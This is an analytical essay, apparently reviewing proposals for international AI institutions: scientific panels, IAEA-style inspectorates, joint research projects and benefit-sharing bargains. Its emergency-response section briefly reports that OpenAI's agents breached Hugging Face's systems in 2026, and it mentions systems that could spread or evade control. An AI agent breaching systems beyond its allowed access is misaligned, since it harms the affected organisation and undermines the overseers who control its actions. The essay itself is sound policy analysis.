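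Maas and Villalobos report the panel's tasks and timetable accurately. They also connect it with the panel that France and Canada were then planning, but they don't say how closely the two were linked. Kemp and colleagues welcomed the French-Canadian panel and wrote that, if it succeeded, it should eventually become truly intergovernmental and cover missing subjects such as weapons. That would enlarge an existing initiative rather than found a new one, so the proposal only just satisfies the review's inclusion rule. Maas co-wrote the advice, so he probably knew about the link that the review omits.

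Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023), in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, give their proposed body six activities:

- a database of incidents in a standard format, with details of each system's purpose, use, training and evaluation
- a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, judged by how many people they affect, for how many hours, and how much is at stake
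- shared data on AI spending, locations and uses
- working groups on the effects of AI in areas such as labor markets, education, media and healthcare
- policy options for governments, possibly including help with legislation and model laws
- an annual report, with forecasts that focus on technologies likely to be in use within two or three years.

The review summarizes these activities correctly, but the fifth doesn't fit its definition of the role. A model law is a recommendation about how to regulate, and Maas and Villalobos count helping states carry out policy as a function of coordination. The registry also goes beyond science, because Mulgan and colleagues would ideally have the Observatory set rules for access to AI models. But they also say it should concentrate more on facts and analysis than on prescription, so filing the Observatory under scientific consensus is defensible.

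The Observatory might not need a new organization either. Carnegie Council (2023), the nonprofit that published the proposal, also included the Observatory in a five-part framework for governing AI. In the framework, the nonprofit warns that a new global body will take time to create and suggests that an existing neutral intermediary could manage the Observatory.

Maas and Villalobos cite two main objections to copying the IPCC, both from Roberts: almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded it, and scientists agree much less about some AI risks than they do about the climate. These are good reasons not to expect an authoritative consensus soon, but weaker reasons not to start assessments, since a more formal panel would need early ones to build on.

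The other objection, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues note, is that researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, while climate researchers have plentiful data and understand the underlying mechanisms well. They still propose an Intergovernmental Panel on Information Technology, which would study search engines, online banking and social media as well as language models. They expect it to have enough leverage to persuade companies to share key data. Mulgan and colleagues suggest rules on access and rewards for whistleblowers. Persuasion may fail when the data would embarrass a company, and access rules need a government to enforce them. A panel that used binding rules to get data would therefore be partly a regulator.

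The UN's new scientific panel addresses some of these doubts. The resolution that created it also covers a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). States separated scientific assessment from political discussion, much as the review does, although United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes the two bodies as interlinked. While governments were still negotiating the panel's form, Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treated its design as a balance between scientific rigor and legitimacy. The eventual procedure has elements of both. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports that an open call drew more than 2,600 applications for 40 places. The Secretary-General proposed the members,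 who serve in a personal capacity, for the General Assembly to appoint.

So governments did not wait two decades, though Roberts's comparison might have suggested they should. The open call reduces the risk of political nominations, which Ho and colleagues raised about their own Commission on Frontier AI. But recruiting good scientists does not give them access to company data, so that objection stands. Now that the UN panel exists, anyone who wants an IPCC for AI has to explain why that panel is not enough, and a plan to strengthen it would fall outside the review's inclusion rule.

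### Political consensus-building and norm-setting

Bodies in this role help states agree on how to respond to a problem, ideally one they have already identified. They provide a place to work out compromises, and they put pressure on states to pursue shared goals. If negotiations over a stricter institution stall, these bodies can issue informal standards in the meantime. This is soft law, meaning norms that influence behavior without being fully binding.

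Political consensus-building and regulatory coordination overlap. Maas and Villalobos say that consensus-building may harmonize national policies to some extent, for instance to reduce trade restrictions, but they also list harmonizing policies as a function of coordination. The practical difference seems to be how much the body does after states agree. A norm-setting forum leaves governments to act on the agreement, while a coordinating body may write detailed rules, help governments apply them or certify the results. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, does not separate the two. Stix's "coordinator" brings together policies, norms or other efforts, and one example is the G20, which Maas and Villalobos list under norm-setting.

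Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give an unusually full argument for starting with soft law. They use a definition by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in which law is hard to the extent that it is precise, obliges states to comply, and gives a third party authority to interpret and implement it. They then consider which side of six tradeoffs between formal and informal institutions suits AI.

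Some considerations favor hard law. Violations would be difficult to detect, and states would have strong incentives to cheat because AI could shift the balance of power between them. But the technology is new, and countries disagree about what to regulate. They are also reluctant to give up authority over military uses or to share information about them. A formal treaty would take time to negotiate, and unregulated applications could do harm in the meantime. Erdélyi and Goldsmith conclude that their International AI Organisation should start informally, with only non-binding instruments. Its neutral host country is meant to limit political conflict and encourage tolerance among members.

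The review describes this first stage correctly, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith also think that strong collective oversight and enforcement will probably be essential in the long run. They cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which began as an informal arrangement and gradually became the World Trade Organization. An AI organization that developed in the same way would end up in the review's coordination or enforcement category. Maas and Villalobos mention this possible path near the end of their review, but they classify the proposal by how it would begin, which is reasonable because the later stage may never come.

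By 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith were also less committed to creating a new organization, which they had first proposed when governments were hardly discussing such institutions. Since then, the OECD had opened an AI policy observatory, UNESCO had begun drafting standards on AI ethics, and the Global Partnership on AI was taking shape. Erdélyi and Goldsmith now thought another institution would be counterproductive as long as one of these could do the work. Maas and Villalobos quote slightly different wording, apparently from another version of the paper, and do not mention this condition.

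Marcus and Reuel's proposed International Agency for AI is harder to place. According to Maas and Villalobos, it would convene experts and develop tools to help find "governance and technical solutions" for safe, secure and peaceful AI. Convening experts could be part of scientific consensus-building, but developing technical tools sounds more like joint research. Nothing in this short description is specifically about helping states reach political agreement. Maas and Villalobos may have put the agency here mainly because its mandate is too broad for the other roles.

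The most common criticism of this role is that a forum open to every country may take years to agree, and then only on the least that everyone can accept. Erdélyi and Goldsmith write that negotiators who want a widely acceptable compromise often use vague language or leave delicate issues unresolved, so countries implement the agreement in conflicting ways and have to negotiate again. Stix adds that the more members a coordinator has, the longer they may spend reaching a common understanding before they can act on it.

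A smaller group avoids some of this delay but has other problems. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition that would promote democratic norms and offer alternatives to digital infrastructure made in China. Its members would already agree on a good deal. Advocates of broader membership reply that excluding countries, above all China, could produce a fractured and ineffective system. Stix makes the related point that a coordinator amplifies its members' shared interests, which may not suit everyone else. Whether delay or exclusion is the greater risk depends on the subject. Like-minded countries can usefully agree among themselves on how to buy AI for public services, but a norm against a dangerous military use would achieve little without a major military power.

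Critics also say that a non-binding agreement can produce the appearance of consensus without changing what states do. Erdélyi and Goldsmith accept that soft law exerts less pressure to comply, but they think its flexibility and the chance it gives states to learn together more than make up for this. They add that binding rules do not necessarily affect behavior more, because governments must also understand the rules and see them as legitimate. One of their examples of a successful informal body is the Basel Committee of banking supervisors. The example is encouraging but not a close parallel, since Erdélyi and Goldsmith expect the members of an AI organization to be very diverse and to disagree about fundamental questions.

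### Coordination of policy and regulation

The third role is to align policies, standards or norms so that countries deal with a common problem coherently. Maas and Villalobos include bodies that regulate a technology in detail, help states implement policy, harmonize national rules, or certify industries and jurisdictions. Some of these bodies also monitor and enforce compliance, which brings them close to the next role, enforcement. But coordination is meant to make national rules consistent, while enforcement is meant to prevent the production, spread or irresponsible use of something dangerous.

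The International AI Organization that Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose would do both. The system covers civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. It would work as follows:

1. States with advanced AI industries set up national regulators and help other states to do the same.
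2. A group of states creates the organization, which works with those regulators on minimum standards for AI companies, data centers and the regulators themselves.
3. Each state applies the standards through its own laws. In one version, it licenses frontier models above a certain amount of computation (10^24 operations, for example), the companies that train them, and data centers with more than, say, 1,000 specialized chips.
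4. The organization certifies states, not companies. It checks whether a state has adopted the required laws and can reliably enforce them.
5. States that lack the expertise to monitor their own companies can ask the organization to do it for them, but the state itself still imposes any penalties.
6. Participating states refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They can also refuse to export chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

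An optional further step would make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, enforcing an international agreement requires some states to use up political goodwill by punishing a violator, and each would rather leave this to others. Here, the penalties would already be in national law, so a state would have to act to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stronger version would be harder to launch. The departure of even a few large markets could also lead others to leave and weaken the arrangement.

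Certifying states instead of companies is mainly a way to protect secrets. Inspectors may need to learn how a frontier system was built to judge whether it is safe, and international inspectors could pass that knowledge to a rival country. Under this plan, national regulators would inspect the leading companies and limit what reaches the international organization. Trager and colleagues concede that some risk remains, because the organization may need to know about the latest methods just to set good standards. For example, a limit on computation becomes outdated when better algorithms achieve more with the same computing power. They suggest confidentiality agreements, restricted staff access, and sometimes accepting a state's recommended standard without a technical explanation, but they do not expect these measures to fully solve the problem.

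International monitoring of jurisdictions is central to this proposal, while each state would oversee companies itself unless it asked for help. Maas and Villalobos wrongly say that the plan has states create domestic regulators "rather than having international jurisdictional monitoring." This is probably a slip in wording, because Villalobos is one of Trager's co-authors and the same passage correctly says that the organization would certify jurisdictions.

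The slip matters for the classification because monitoring is one of the functions that distinguish enforcement from milder forms of coordination. Trager and colleagues credit the organization they propose with standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement in their comparison of institutions. They give the IAEA only a qualified mark for enforcement, because it refers violations to the UN Security Council. Yet Maas and Villalobos use the IAEA as their leading precedent for enforcement and list the proposed organization only under coordination.

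Maas and Villalobos discuss the similar Advanced AI Governance Organization, proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, under both roles, perhaps because it might inspect large data centers itself. But certification backed by trade barriers is also a form of enforcement, so listing Trager's organization under both roles would have been more consistent.

Trager and colleagues cite the record of older bodies as evidence that their plan is feasible. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures show great improvement under such regimes, but they don't establish how much of it the regimes caused. Aircraft also became much safer for technical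 reasons. The task force figures measure compliance rather than money laundering itself, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the task force's effectiveness is hard to assess.

Chowdhury's proposed global body for generative AI, as Maas and Villalobos describe it, would take advice from industry but make independent decisions that bind companies directly. It could require changes to the design or use of a generative AI model, or stop its use. All companies that create or use generative AI would pay for the body without conditions, presumably so that they could not use funding to influence its decisions.

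Chowdhury's body would be much more intrusive than one that certifies national regulators, and its power to halt a model is a power of enforcement. In Trager's system, each government enforces the rules at home, and the threat of losing access to foreign markets gives it a reason to do so. The review mentions no similar mechanism to make companies comply with Chowdhury's body. Without national laws or a treaty behind them, its binding decisions would depend on the companies' consent.

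Other proposals under coordination are milder. Kemp and colleagues suggest a Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law, which would connect existing work on subjects such as shipping, road traffic and cybercrime and promote treaties where there are gaps. Its precedent is the UN Environment Programme. The review describes Stix's European AI Agency as a body that would analyze gaps in AI policy and develop policies to fill them. This is accurate but leaves out investigator and coordinator, two of the four possible purposes Stix uses the agency to illustrate. Omitting coordinator is odd because the review lists the agency under coordination.

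Critics of this role doubt that governments will cooperate on more than technical matters. Von Ingersleben found that technical experts from rival countries such as the United States and China readily work together on AI standards in transnational standards organizations, but that governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical standards. Castel and Castel add that international conventions are difficult to monitor and control. Trager and colleagues propose only minimum safety standards, which partly avoids the need for cooperation on ethics, and link certification to trade to address the difficulty of monitoring and control.

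They also admit that AI differs from their precedents in an important way, because the major powers share an interest in safe aviation and in keeping nuclear weapons from spreading but have diverging interests in regulating AI. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still giving other countries a voice.

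They would also let a smaller group of countries begin without waiting for everyone. Aligned states share information more readily, but limiting the group involves the same tradeoff between breadth and depth that political forums face. The stakes are higher here for the countries left out, which could lose access to export markets and chips. As a compromise, Trager and colleagues propose applying one set of standards globally and letting smaller groups adopt stricter ones among themselves.

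## What the review files under enforcement, emergency response, joint research and benefit distribution

The coordination proposals leave most of the work to national governments. In the other four roles, the international body would do more itself, by stopping dangerous projects, responding to emergencies, carrying out research, or sharing what AI produces.

### Enforcement

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos list six mechanisms that enforcement bodies use to keep dangerous technology in check, and add confidence-building measures as a supporting seventh. Here each has an example, either from an existing arrangement or from a proposal for AI:

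| Mechanism | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoria | States forbid an activity, for good or for a time | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Non-proliferation regimes | States without a technology agree not to acquire it | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Export-control lists | Supplier states agree which goods to restrict | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| Monitoring and verification | Inspectors or sensors check that states keep their promises | IAEA safeguards |
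| Licensing | An activity needs approval in advance | PauseAI's agency, which would approve large training runs |
| Registries | A body tracks key materials or equipment | Balwit's suggested registry of advanced AI chips |
| Confidence-building measures | States make their conduct more transparent | Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over other members |

Some of these mechanisms need much more institutional capacity than others. Inspections require trained staff with access to other countries' facilities, whereas supplier states can agree on an export list among themselves.

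Nindler proposes an International Enforcement Agency to carry out a treaty on safe AI research and development. The agency would draft safety protocols. Its precedents are the IAEA's inspections and the commission preparing to verify the nuclear test ban. Its mission would be to increase AI's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and to make sure its assistance serves no military purpose. The wording closely follows the IAEA's statute, with AI in place of atomic energy. Because the agency would give assistance, it would distribute benefits as well as enforce rules, but Maas and Villalobos discuss it only under enforcement.

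In extreme cases, Nindler would back the agency with Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which the Security Council can authorize force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, which lead AI development. The threat of force would therefore be credible only against a country that no permanent member wanted to protect.

Two other early proposals go further, requiring states to give up far more authority than they have given the IAEA. Turchin and others describe a UN-backed control agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government" for the purpose of containing AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose a global watchdog that would track AGI programs and have legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful ones.

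OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, proposes a narrower inspection authority, covering only projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they meet safety standards, restrict how widely a developer deploys them, and set levels of security. Tracking the use of computing power and energy would make this more practical. Companies could begin by voluntarily adopting parts of the scheme, and individual countries could then implement it before any international agency existed.

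The three founders want the agency to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits for work below the threshold. The founders say this exempted every system of the time, including OpenAI's own, because they considered those systems about as risky as other internet technologies. They do not say where the threshold should be, who would set it, or what the agency could do if a country refused an inspection.

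The same statement offers two other ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could create one project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year. The first is joint research and the second is a kind of partial moratorium, but Maas and Villalobos describe only the inspection authority.

OpenAI still supports the general idea. Its *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026) calls for an international organization that would make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs to catch up. In September 2026, Altman asked the UN Security Council for international AI standards. A day earlier, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Without American participation,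 the authority could not inspect OpenAI.

Several critics think the IAEA is the wrong precedent. Stewart argues that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh, seal and film uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. One reply is to monitor the hardware instead. OpenAI's founders suggest monitoring computing power, Balwit suggests monitoring chips, and Guest would combine on-site inspections with verification mechanisms built into the chips. Monitoring hardware might reveal a large training run, but it would do little about copies of a finished model, which need much less hardware to run.

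Stewart thinks the IAEA's advisory missions offer better lessons than its safeguards. In these missions, outside experts assess whether a country's regulators are ready for a nuclear program. A body that did this for AI would resemble the one Trager and colleagues propose, which would certify national regulators. If Stewart is right, some of the work people expect from an "IAEA for AI" belongs under coordination.

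Sepasspour and Law note that the IAEA took forty years to gain strong verification powers. It issued its first safeguards document in 1961 and became a leading body in non-proliferation only after the treaty of 1968. AI may advance too quickly for an inspectorate to develop that slowly. But an AI inspectorate might develop faster, because the IAEA's later steps depended on new agreements between states, and governments could reach such agreements sooner for AI if they were sufficiently alarmed. The founders' plan to begin with voluntary commitments and national rules would also allow some oversight in the meantime.

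Drexel and Depp doubt that states would ever agree to such intrusive oversight, even if it were technically possible. The American position in 2026 supports their doubt, at least for now. Howard objects to the goal itself, arguing that central control over access to frontier AI would mainly benefit already powerful companies and anyone willing to steal their models. The founders' exemption for projects below a certain threshold partly answers this concern, but the concern remains for projects above it.

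Kaushik and Korda say that regulating AI indiscriminately would be like regulating the idea of nuclear fission. Their objection applies to a general ban, but less to an agency that deals only with the largest systems. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. For example, it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her conclusion supports studying the IAEA, but it isn't a reason to copy it.

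Few authors explain what would happen to a state that broke the rules. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) says that discussion of enforcement mechanisms for an AI treaty is only just emerging. It recommends studying the International Criminal Court, though not as a model of best practice.

### Stabilization and emergency response

Institutions in the fifth role keep a new technology, or an emergency, from damaging social stability and international peace. Maas and Villalobos give them three functions:

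- to find and reduce weaknesses that could turn an accident into a wider crisis
- to give early warning of incidents and coordinate the response
- to make states' behavior around AI more transparent and predictable, so that they do not slide into a war that nobody intended.

The Financial Stability Board is a precedent for the first function. For the second, Maas and Villalobos suggest the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency and the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They had not seen other authors apply either one to AI.

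The third function overlaps with enforcement, under which Maas and Villalobos put confidence-building measures. Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others, for example, discuss marking autonomous weapons, limiting where they operate, and restricting the use of AI in nuclear operations. They would group such measures under an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement. One precedent is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships. The proposed agreement would reduce the risk that an autonomous system starts a conflict by accident and make it clearer whether a human intended what the system did.

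Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that these measures contribute to stability "as under Model 5", their number for this role. They have reason to file the measures under enforcement, because transparency also helps states trust that others are obeying a ban. But the Incidents Agreement is meant to prevent accidental war, so it would fit at least as well under Model 5.

*The New Geopolitics of Converging Risks* (Pauwels, 2019) proposes a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence. "Convergence" means combining AI with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses, such as biotechnology, robotics and cyber tools. A strategic foresight team inside the UN would bring together public and private organizations and give them a shared method for thinking about the future. They would write scenarios, identify who has a stake in each combination of technologies, and develop responsible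 ways for the UN to use technology to prevent crises.

Maas and Villalobos present the Observatory as an early warning body, but it would be more useful for developing scenarios of what might happen over a period of years, and so finding weaknesses in advance, than for alerting governments to something happening now. It would also be part of the UN, so it only loosely fits the review's focus on new institutions.

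The other proposal in this role is Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board, which would work with national regulators and international standards bodies to keep geopolitics stable as AI changes quickly. It could also stop companies from moving to countries with laxer rules, govern open-source AI, and block uploads of highly dangerous models. Stopping companies from moving is closer to coordination, and blocking uploads is a form of enforcement. As Maas and Villalobos describe them, neither the Board nor the Observatory has a procedure for reporting an incident or organizing the response.

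Maas and Villalobos raise the objection to this role that a response may come too late once a dangerous system is in use. The objection is strongest for a system that can spread or evade control, because governments might not be able to agree on countermeasures or carry them out in time. It is weaker for the first and third functions, which are preventive, and for incidents that develop slowly or could happen again elsewhere. The convention on nuclear accidents, for example, gives neighboring countries time to protect people, even though it does not stop a reactor from failing.

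After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026, other companies had reason to want the details quickly. ABC News reports that at the Security Council that September, Altman asked for fast, accurate incident reporting and for secure channels for governments and companies to share information about safety incidents. A body that ran those channels would fit the emergency response function better than either proposal in the review.

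### Joint research

In the sixth role, states work together to solve a problem or reach a goal. Maas and Villalobos distinguish between projects to speed up AI in general, partly so that countries need not race each other, and projects to speed up safety research. Some proposals would also forbid anyone else from doing the same work, which brings them close to enforcement.

Slusallek's "CERN for AI" is at the open end of the range. Participants would share data and knowledge freely, and the project would speed up the development and adoption of AI for the benefit of all people and the environment. LAION, an open-source AI organization, likewise calls for a shared supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. The United States and allied countries would build it, and their elected institutions could oversee it.

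Other authors focus more on who may join. Daniel Zhang and others at Stanford propose a Multilateral AI Research Institute for the United States and like-minded allies. Its members would first agree on research practices, then study AI and its risks, governance and economic effects. Fischer and Wenger would also start with like-minded states, but they want their "neutral hub" to open eventually to every state and perhaps have a formal link with the UN. Besides doing research, the hub would develop norms for using AI and train researchers, so it would also partly fill the second role.

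Kemp and others prefer to start at the UN, with a UN AI Research Organization that would build AI in the public interest, including systems that help countries meet international targets. Its secondary goal would be to do basic research on better AI techniques as safely and carefully as possible. The proposal emphasizes the purpose of the research more than its openness. The systems would serve public goals that companies may neglect, so the organization's role would be close to benefit distribution.

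The most detailed proposal for safety research is the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues. De Neufville and Baum suggest a clearinghouse for AI research, which could correct general underinvestment in basic research, ethics and safety. Each company or country benefits from such work whether or not it funds it, so each has a reason to leave it to others. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy propose a more ambitious Benevolent AGI Treaty, under which a special UN agency would develop AGI as a humanitarian goal with no strategic purpose. Together with the watchdog they propose for enforcement, this agency could have a near-monopoly.

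Dewey proposes a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development. The precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which states would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an Atomic Development Authority. A single project would have no rivals to outrun, so it could take as long as safety requires. Dewey admits the idea may be politically impossible. The Multilateral AGI Consortium is a more recent version of the proposal.

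The Baruch Plan's history gives some support to Dewey's doubts. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the debate over international control from 1944 to 1951. As Hatz summarizes their account, the shock of the atomic bomb made people take seriously, for a few years, proposals that would normally have seemed naive. Support then faded because of Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and others add that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. China might see a joint AI project the same way if Americans designed it and American companies supplied most of its technology. Although the Baruch Plan failed, the episode shows that governments can consider radical plans after a shock.

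The two main worries about the AI Safety Project, that it would draw safety staff away from companies and that models would leak, apply to any joint safety research. Ho and colleagues would limit leaks by dividing information among teams, controlling access to models and reviewing work internally before release. These measures make a project safer but less like Slusallek's, where knowledge is shared freely. An open project has fewer secrets to leak, but its openness makes it a poor place to study a model that would be dangerous if misused.

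Leaks could destroy a monopoly. In work that Hatz reviews, Ord notes that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and argues that key ideas about AI would reach rival teams even with security like that of Los Alamos. The AI project would then have little time to work safely ahead of them.

Kaushik and Korda doubt that any large government project could greatly accelerate work on alignment, meaning the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They argue that the Manhattan Project had one clear goal, while AI safety researchers disagree about what they are trying to achieve and how to do it. This is a good argument against a crash program with a single plan, but a weaker one against a project that supports several approaches at once. Stix's "European Artificial Intelligence megaproject" could support several, because it has a central headquarters and a network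 of affiliated laboratories that do most of the research. Other authors avoid the problem by choosing a narrower subject, such as the use of AI in climate science or health.

### Distribution of benefits and access

Institutions that distribute benefits give countries or people access to a technology they lack, often because they are poor. Access may be unrestricted, as it largely is for the vaccines Gavi supplies, or conditional when recipients could misuse the technology. Conditional access overlaps with enforcement, because a threat to withdraw a benefit can make states follow rules.

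The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed an International Digital Democracy Initiative, through which allies would coordinate foreign assistance to promote AI that fits democratic values. The Elders' proposed agency and Ho and colleagues' Frontier AI Collaborative also fall into this category. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), Altman proposed another conditional scheme in 2026, a US-led international forum that would offer the technology to countries and companies that take part and obey its standards.

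Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyze when such an exchange would hold without anyone to enforce it. In their preliminary paper, they use a mathematical model of two states, one ahead of the other, that compete to build "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. The model works as follows:

1. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
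2. Any discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough. The first state to reach it gains a lasting benefit, and the other suffers a lasting loss. Neither knows how many discoveries it will take.
3. Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one less advanced discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. It keeps the final breakthrough for itself.
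4. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the bargain ends and both go back to acting as they would without one, which usually means racing.

The leader is then sure to arrive first, the laggard receives technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents. Whether they accept depends largely on how far apart they are. A simplified example with invented numbers, which is only illustrative and not from the paper, shows why. Suppose that:

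- winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0
- in a race, accidents caused by the laggard cost the leader 20
- the laggard's own research earns it 5 after costs, apart from any chance of winning
- sharing moves 25 from the leader to the laggard.

The bargain then gives the leader 75 and the laggard 25. The alternative is a race:

| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Leader's payoff from a race | Laggard's payoff from a race | Result |
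|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 45 | The laggard refuses the bargain |
| 10% | 70 | 15 | Both accept |
| 1% | 79 | 6 | The leader refuses |

In the first case, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. In the last, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would lose more by sharing than it would gain, and the laggard still races because the benefits of its research outweigh the expense. The gap must therefore be neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". With one set of values in their model, the bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

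If research instead left the laggard with a net loss of 5, a 1% chance of winning would not be worth pursuing. The laggard would drop out, and the leader would have no reason to share anything. This is one form of the "Hopeless Laggard effect", in which a large enough lead prevents a race. In the other form, the leader shares to avoid the accidents that a distant laggard would cause.

Maas and Villalobos say the bargain rests on the Hopeless Laggard effect, in which both sides gain from sharing when there is a clear leader. In the paper on that effect, this is true only under some conditions. A clear lead can also end the race without sharing, or leave the leader unwilling to share while the race continues. This matters for an institution that would depend on the leader's generosity. Trump told the UN in 2026 that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there. A government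 that believes this may see little reason to give technology away.

Higher stakes can make a bargain easier. If winning were worth 1,000 in the example, a leader facing a laggard with a 1% chance would get 970 from a race and 975 from the bargain. The laggard would get 15 from a race and 25 from the bargain, so both would accept. Even a small risk of losing something very valuable can justify sharing it. But a laggard with a 10% chance would now refuse.

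The leader could also pay the laggard to stay out. Maas and Villalobos mention this option, but Stafford and Trager find that it can fail where sharing technology succeeds, and vice versa. Payment can fail because the laggard falls further behind as the leader advances alone, until it can no longer threaten to race and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing keeps the gap constant, which preserves the threat.

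Perfect monitoring is not essential either. Stafford and Trager consider one version in which the laggard can do research secretly and another in which the leader can hide its discoveries. A bargain is still possible in both, though under fewer conditions. They still think real agreements would often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

They compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, but many states without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Late in the negotiations, the superpowers added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Other causes also contributed to this restraint, including American promises to protect allies. One historian, Swango, disputes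 that the treaty was a technology bargain, since in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping the states that gave up weapons and was willing to help some that had not signed.

An institution like the IAEA could arrange a similar exchange for AI by sharing knowledge with states that promise not to do certain research. It could also help organize sanctions against states that break the promise, which would make it an enforcement body too. But the model has only two states, and it assumes that people can measure AI knowledge in units and separate ordinary advances from the dangerous breakthrough. Stafford and Trager also leave out the interests of everyone else. They acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, humanity might do better with a complete ban on some research than with an agreement that lets the leader continue.

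The chief risk of distributing AI's benefits is that it also spreads the danger. The evidence from nuclear technology is mixed. Stafford and Trager cite some studies which find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons program. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that experts still debate whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good. A distributor of AI could reduce the risk by offering finished services instead of the models themselves, since it could then cut off users who broke the rules. But the recipients would remain dependent on the supplier.

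Poorer countries might also belong to the institution but have little influence over it. Veale and others criticize many "AI for Good" initiatives for a "paradox of participation", in which people from poorer countries take part superficially, without the resources or reforms they need to participate meaningfully. Maas and Villalobos expect similar complaints about bodies that distribute benefits, especially if access is conditional. Altman's forum could draw such complaints because the United States would lead it and it would reward countries for following its standards. Giving recipient countries votes on the conditions and money for their own experts would address the criticism more directly than adding members would.

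## Proposals that fit several roles or none

Sorting by role works well for a body with one main job, such as a laboratory or a scientific panel, but many proposed AI institutions would do several jobs. Some proposals describe more than one body, and a few describe none. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos still give most of these proposals a single role. The proposals are hard to classify for different reasons, so no single change to the categories would accommodate them all.

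### Packages

One of the largest packages is Robert Whitfield's plan for a UN Framework Convention on AI. It comes from a working group of the World Federalist Movement, which campaigns for stronger global institutions. Whitfield writes in *Engaging with AI Global Governance* that the group produced its report in November 2020. The plan's precedent is the UN climate convention and the institutions that have developed around it.

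A framework convention works in two stages. States first agree on a broad treaty, and then add protocols that specify their obligations. In Whitfield's plan, a Protocol on AI would contain the first enforceable rules. Three new bodies would support the convention:

- an AI Global Authority, to carry out inspections, particularly of military AI
- an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, to give scientific, technical and policy advice
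- a parliamentary assembly, to supervise the regime and give it democratic input.

Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a parliamentary assembly at the UN, says that a dedicated AI Assembly would do the supervising until the UN has such a body.

Maas and Villalobos list the whole package under enforcement, a role that fits the Authority and the Protocol. The panel is closer to scientific consensus-building, although their definition of that role leaves out policy recommendations. The assembly fits none of the seven roles, because it would supervise other institutions instead of dealing with AI directly. It also doesn't clearly match any of the thirteen kinds of organization they set aside.

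The plan would also change roles over time. The convention alone would mainly be a political agreement, and enforcement would start with the Protocol. Maas and Villalobos therefore classify Whitfield's plan by its later stage, but classify Erdélyi and Goldsmith's International AI Organisation by its informal beginning. The difference is partly justified because the Protocol is part of Whitfield's plan, whereas Erdélyi and Goldsmith only expect that stronger enforcement will eventually be necessary. But Maas and Villalobos don't give a rule for proposals that develop in stages.

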